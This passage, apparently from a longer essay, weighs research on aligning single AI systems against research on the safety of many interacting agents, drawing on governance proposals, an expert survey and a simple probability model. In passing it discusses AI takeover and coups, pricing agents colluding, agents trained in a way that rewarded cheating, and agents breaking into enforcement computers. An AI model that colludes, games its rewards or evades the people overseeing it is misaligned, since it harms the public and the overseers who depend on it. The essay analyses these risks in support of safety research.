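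Solving alignment would not remove this danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought analysis, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. These figures rest largely on gut feeling, but they suggest that the most important barriers are those that restrain governments.

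The proposals differ greatly in how far anyone has tried them, and in how much they rely on trustworthy AI.

| Proposal | How far it has got | What trustworthy AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and records | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept a log in their simulation; the directory of owners is only a description | Read more records than people can |
| Warnings, fines and repair | Simulated | Judge anything that isn't a number |
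| Circuit breakers | Stock exchanges use them; only described for AI agents | Recognise unfamiliar kinds of trouble |
| Fees and deposits | Only described for AI agents | Decide who loses a deposit |
| Mixed models | Tried in simulated markets, with little effect on collusion | Catch other models' mistakes |
| Tests of groups | Laboratories run them | Play the attackers |
| Expiry dates | Tried, as with Intelsat | Nothing, unless AI enforces the law |
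| Limits on space resources | The 1967 treaty is in force; the new clauses are only described | Help check for violations |
| Barriers to coups | Divided government is old; the rules for AI are only described | Refuse an illegal order |

### One strong authority or many powers

Most of the tools for controlling agents would also give someone power over people. Under the DeepMind plan, the market could automatically cancel an agent's identity and freeze its assets. If agents did most of the buying and selling, a person whose agents lost their identities might be unable to pay the rent. A government could use the same escalating warnings, fines and suspensions against its critics as well as price-fixers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever captured the central infrastructure could turn it into a weapon. Whoever captured it might also keep control for a very long time if their staff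 were loyal AIs.

The technologist Ramez Naam, who was born under a dictatorship in Egypt, considers this the greatest risk. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues for giving people wide access to many competing models. The owners of a website or a power station could use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. Companies could also use their AI systems to check one another's, which is impossible if there is only one system. Naam expects competition to last because customers can switch very easily from one language model to another.

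In an earlier essay, *two ai futures to choose from*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a single controller, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes mostly from thought experiments. Naam accepts that a world of many AI systems would have accidents and crimes, as the world did after the invention of printing, but thinks such a world could recover from them.

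The best argument for central enforcement is that a single actor can cause some disasters. Suppose 10,000 organisations have AI that could design a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% a year. With ten organisations, it would be about 0.01%. The others' good behaviour helps only if they can contain the virus in time. Such a disaster could also destroy the plural world that Naam wants to protect. One of Naam's readers made a similar point by imagining a world with "a wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

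An authority could try to prevent these disasters by enforcing a few prohibitions, leaving people free to disagree about almost everything else. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The body would inspect only AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could require audits and restrict how companies used the resulting systems. It would work to reduce existential risk, while each country would still decide what an AI should be allowed to say.

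The number of organisations able to build a dangerous system might not stay small. Suppose such a system costs $1 billion to build today and the cost halves every year. After ten years, it would cost about $1 million. Inspectors who began with a handful of companies would then have to watch thousands of organisations or give up. If the cost kept falling, they would eventually need to watch almost everyone.

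Naam would reconsider if an AI model could pose a serious risk of extinction by itself, which is close to the danger OpenAI's inspectors would be there to prevent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous a single model can become. An authority limited to existential risk has little to do if no model is that dangerous. If some are, Naam's test supports restricting them, but not giving control to a single ruler.

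MacAskill looks for ways to have a strong authority that no single party controls. A coalition of democracies could run the leading AI project with power balanced among its members, or one country could lead while several companies shared the work. Countries outside the project could keep some influence through the supply of advanced chips, which depends on Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If the authority had a fixed term and refused to step down when it ended, these countries could cut off its supply, but that threat would work only while the authority still needed their chips.

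## The dispute over where safety effort should go

Most of these proposals exist only on paper, and turning them into working institutions would take years of effort from people who could be doing something else. Someone who accepts that individually safe AI systems can be unsafe together still has to decide whether the next safety researcher should study how the systems behave together or study a single system. Much of the disagreement is about who else will do the work.

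### What companies will pay for

In the discussion of the 2021 Production Web essay, Critch argued that technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told, so they will keep paying for work on aligning individual systems, and one more researcher adds little there. Critch thought companies and countries have much less reason to pay for research on how they could all bargain with one another and keep their agreements. Critch promised to reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

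Critch's advice was for newcomers, especially people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable. Critch wasn't asking alignment researchers to switch. The advice also reflected Critch's view that a race to extinction between cultures was much more likely than a takeover by a single power, which Critch put at about 3% at most.

Christiano disagreed about what companies would achieve without help. Few people were working on alignment at the time, so each new researcher expanded the field by a large proportion. Research fields are hard to expand quickly, so early work makes later spending more useful, and AI might advance too fast for work that started late to catch up. Christiano also expected many customers to be content with a misaligned system, as long as it kept the board happy and passed every audit people could carry out. In that case, the market would pay only for the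 appearance of alignment.

Later events support that last point. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want obedient agents, but its training still rewarded some of them for cheating, which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

Critch's argument also needs updating. Companies now sell teams of agents, so they pay for some research on how agents work together, but they have a commercial reason to do this mainly for agents with the same owner. For example, a software company gains if its coding agents coordinate well, while a petrol company gains nothing if its pricing agent refuses to collude with competitors. The neglected part of the problem is probably smaller than it was in 2021, and consists mostly of conflicts between owners and harm to outsiders.

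### Großmann's three claims

Großmann makes a more sweeping case against the idea that researchers can solve alignment once and for all, after which AI development can safely go ahead. Großmann finds this idea even among AI's fiercest critics, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

The first claim is that alignment is not well defined. People's values conflict and change, and AI may help to change them. If people who work with AI agents every day become more comfortable letting them make decisions, a system that takes over more decisions might count as aligned, even though it would have failed by the standards those people held before. The facts can change too. Helping a drug company improve how a protein binds may be harmless today but dangerous next year if a new pathogen turns out to rely on similar binding.

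One answer is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The objection is weaker against a narrow target, such as using only tools on an approved list, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify such targets.

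The next claim is that alignment is not solvable, in the sense that nobody can guarantee it. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given alignment property. Even for simple neural networks, checking every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. Training relies on stand-ins for what people want, such as ratings, and a system can learn to satisfy those instead. Rare failures also add up over millions of uses.

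These are good reasons not to wait for a proof of safety, but they give little reason to move effort elsewhere, because no one can guarantee that a market regulator or a treaty will work either. The mathematical results concern the worst case. A researcher who cut the failure rate from one in a million to one in a hundred million would do a great deal of good without proving the system safe.

The claim most relevant to priorities is that alignment would not be sufficient. Großmann cites research on software that tells police where to patrol. Patrols record more crime where they go, the software learns from those records, and it sends more patrols to the same streets. This concentration can keep growing even if the police record crime accurately wherever they are. In another example, a small group of hackers encounters unfamiliar software that would normally make them give up. An AI system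 explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each answer is permissible by itself, but together they make the attack possible.

Neither example needs many AI systems, so they support the point that a system's effects depend on its surroundings, which is broader than composition. Großmann relies on experiments for evidence about groups of agents. Because none of these experiments began with agents known to be perfectly aligned, they are evidence only that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups. The formal models are much better evidence for the claim about perfectly aligned agents.

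### One research problem or two

In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) would rather merge the two kinds of research than move people between them. They imagine AI agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company working to get medical aid to earthquake victims. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants cheap routes.

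The agents might agree on a plan that delivers everything quickly but leaves the worst-hit region until last. The group would still get full marks on a test of speed, and each agent would pass a test of whether it serves its owner. Carichon and colleagues therefore recommend studying how agents align with people and how they align with one another as a single problem, with tests designed for it and rules that make it possible to trace who was responsible.

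Their predictions come largely from studies of human groups, in which people defer to confident leaders, hide information from rivals and cheat more when the winner takes everything. They ask readers to treat these parallels as hypotheses, since findings about people may not hold for AI. That caution was sensible, because in the later team experiments diffusion of responsibility fitted the sepsis results well but the news results badly.

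### The case for staying with single systems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano. Critch's version presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano's as a failure of intent alignment, meaning that the AI systems weren't trying to do what people wanted. Shah thought both failures made the story much more plausible, and greatly reducing either would make it implausible. His best guess was that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, other things being equal.

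Shah, however, thought the choice of topic mattered less than which one interested the researcher more. The guess also concerned technical research as the field stood in 2021, so it gives little guidance to an economist or a competition lawyer.

A more direct objection is that misaligned agents would defeat any institution built out of them. Suppose nine AI judges decide by majority vote whether a company has broken a rule, and their errors are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if companies have learned to mislead the judges, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

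So the objection holds only for agents below some standard. Human institutions, including courts, have always had to work with imperfect people. But a vote by nine judges may add almost nothing to one judge's decision if all nine are copies of one model.

Others would leave coordination to AI systems, on the view that aligning each system would solve most of the remaining problems. Carl Shulman doubted that technical research on groups of agents was especially useful, because aligned systems could do that research themselves once they were clever enough. Another reader added that even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to redesign itself to cooperate if it saw some chance that its rivals were doing the same.

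One problem with this is timing, since Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI, when no such adviser would be available. Another is that a loyal AI might still give bad advice. A third reader imagined a war between two countries whose military AI systems were loyal but bad at bargaining. Each system sincerely advised its leaders to commit to automatic retaliation, and they trusted it because it had been excellent at everything else. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to be given such a job should also be able to forecast the danger. That may be true, but leaders would want to test that ability before relying on it, and designing the tests is the sort of research Shulman proposed to leave until later.

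### Vague targets and claims nobody can test

Researchers also need a definite problem to work on, and "make the whole system safe" is too vague to be one. The definition of "holistic alignment" in Carichon and colleagues has the same weakness. It requires an agent to have objectives that fit those of other agents, respect the variety of users' values, and ensure humanity's well-being. No experiment could establish that even a scheduling assistant meets all three conditions.

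Researchers can make system-level safety concrete by studying particular harms. They have measured how far prices rise above the competitive level, how many sepsis patients a team's program misses, and whether an agent still waits for permission when it expects another agent to act. These measurements are as definite as those in research on single systems, but they are also narrow. For example, a low price in a simulated market is no evidence about who will control the army.

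Both sides of the dispute use the word "misalignment" broadly enough to cause problems. Christiano called Critch's drifting company misaligned, and if the word is used that way, it is hard to describe any disaster that aligned systems could cause. De Marzo and colleagues applied it even to opinions about cats and dogs, which makes misaligned groups very easy to find. If the word covers every bad outcome, no observation could count against the claim that misalignment was the cause.

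Großmann suggests borrowing from the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known beforehand. Researchers could apply the same rule in an experiment by writing down what each agent should do, checking that it does this both alone and when it meets other agents, and only then putting the group to work. If the group did harm even though every agent kept to its description, the result would support system-level research, whereas harm caused by agents breaking their descriptions would support work on better individual alignment.

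### What 272 experts said

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

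For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk, which covers conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI systems.

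Multi-agent risk ranked outside the top five for severity, and outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. These rankings are weak evidence against system-level research. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's goals, the risk closest to a failure of individual alignment, is also outside both top fives. The five most severe risks do include competition between developers or states, and the concentration of power. Both are system-level risks as much as price fixing is, but the survey counts them separately from multi-agent risk.

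| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing conflicting goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

One anonymous expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If that is right, a list of separate risks will always understate their importance, because the harm they contribute to appears under other headings, such as cyberattacks or false information. The same expert thought that ordinary measures could deal with much of it, such as making AI systems easier to understand and controlling what each deployed system can do. Someone could therefore agree with the expert's description and still prefer to fund work on single systems. Another expert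 worried that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they couldn't switch them off to find out what was wrong.

A survey like this can show what well-informed people believe and why, but its percentages are less reliable as forecasts. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who study a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled general forecasters do. Small differences in rank mean little because the top five risks had average severity ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, and different experts rated different risks. The survey also ended months before the attack on Hugging Face, and its five-year horizon excludes most of what people fear about lock-in.

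The biggest gap for setting priorities, which Saeri and colleagues point out, is that they didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. Money may be better spent on a moderate risk with a cheap remedy than on a severe one that nobody can do anything about.

### Multiplying the chances

A simple model brings in the cost. Suppose a good outcome requires both aligned systems and a safe whole. Let a be the chance that developers solve individual alignment, and let s be the chance that, if they do, the whole stays safe. The chance of a good outcome is then

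a × s

If a is 40% and s is 80%, the chance of success is a × s, or 32%. Raising a by ten points increases it to 40%, while raising s by ten points increases it only to 36%. A point added to one factor adds more when the other is higher, so if raising either by a point takes the same effort, it is better to raise the lower one.

They may not cost the same. Suppose a grant could raise a by two points or s by six. Spent on alignment, it would add 1.6 points to the chance of a good outcome (0.8 × 2). Spent on the safety of the whole, it would add 2.4 (0.4 × 6). The money should now go to the factor that is already higher, because each point of it costs a third as much. In general, if a point of a costs cₐ and a point of s costs cₛ, alignment is the better investment when

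s / cₐ > a / cₛ

Critch and Shulman can both be read as making claims about these costs. Critch expects companies to raise a whatever anyone else does. If they will raise it to 90%, an outside donor achieves nothing by paying for alignment, and each point of s becomes worth 0.9 points instead of 0.4. Shulman expects aligned AI to raise s whatever people do beforehand. If it will raise s to 95%, the donor achieves nothing by paying for system-level safety, and each point of a is worth 0.95 points.

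### When the two parts are linked

The formula works only if s is the chance of a safe whole given that alignment succeeds. People may instead multiply a by the overall chance of a safe whole. Suppose aligned advisers help people coordinate, so the whole stays safe 80% of the time if alignment succeeds but only 20% of the time if it fails. If a is 40%, the overall chance of a safe whole is 44%. Multiplying 40% by 44% gives about 18%, but the true chance of getting both alignment and a safe whole is 32%. The mistake also makes the two investments look almost equally good, although a percentage point added to a is worth twice as much as one added to s.

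A single project can also change both numbers. Better alignment might give a would-be dictator a loyal army. If it raised a from 40% to 45% but lowered s from 80% to 77%, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 32% to 34.7% instead of 36%, about a third less than the expected gain. An agreement that slowed a race between companies might raise both numbers by giving the companies more time to test their systems.

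The assumption that a good outcome needs both parts may be wrong. Shah thought that fixing either failure would make Critch's story implausible. If success on either side were always enough, and the two were independent, the chance of disaster would be (1 − a) × (1 − s), which is 12% with the original numbers. Raising a by 10 percentage points would lower it to 10%, while raising s by the same amount would lower it to 6%. It would then be better to raise the higher number, which reverses the earlier advice.

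The truth probably lies somewhere in between, depending on how well institutions can protect people from misaligned AI systems. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of working, and institutions succeed 80% of the time when it works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a good outcome is then 50%. Raising the chance that alignment works by ten points brings it to 55%, while making institutions ten points more reliable in both cases brings it to 60%. But if institutions were helpless against misaligned systems, making them ten points more reliable when alignment works would add only four points, and ten points of alignment would add eight. Fines and suspensions did restrain the pricing agents in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated markets, but agents that can break into the computers enforcing the rules would be much harder to restrain.
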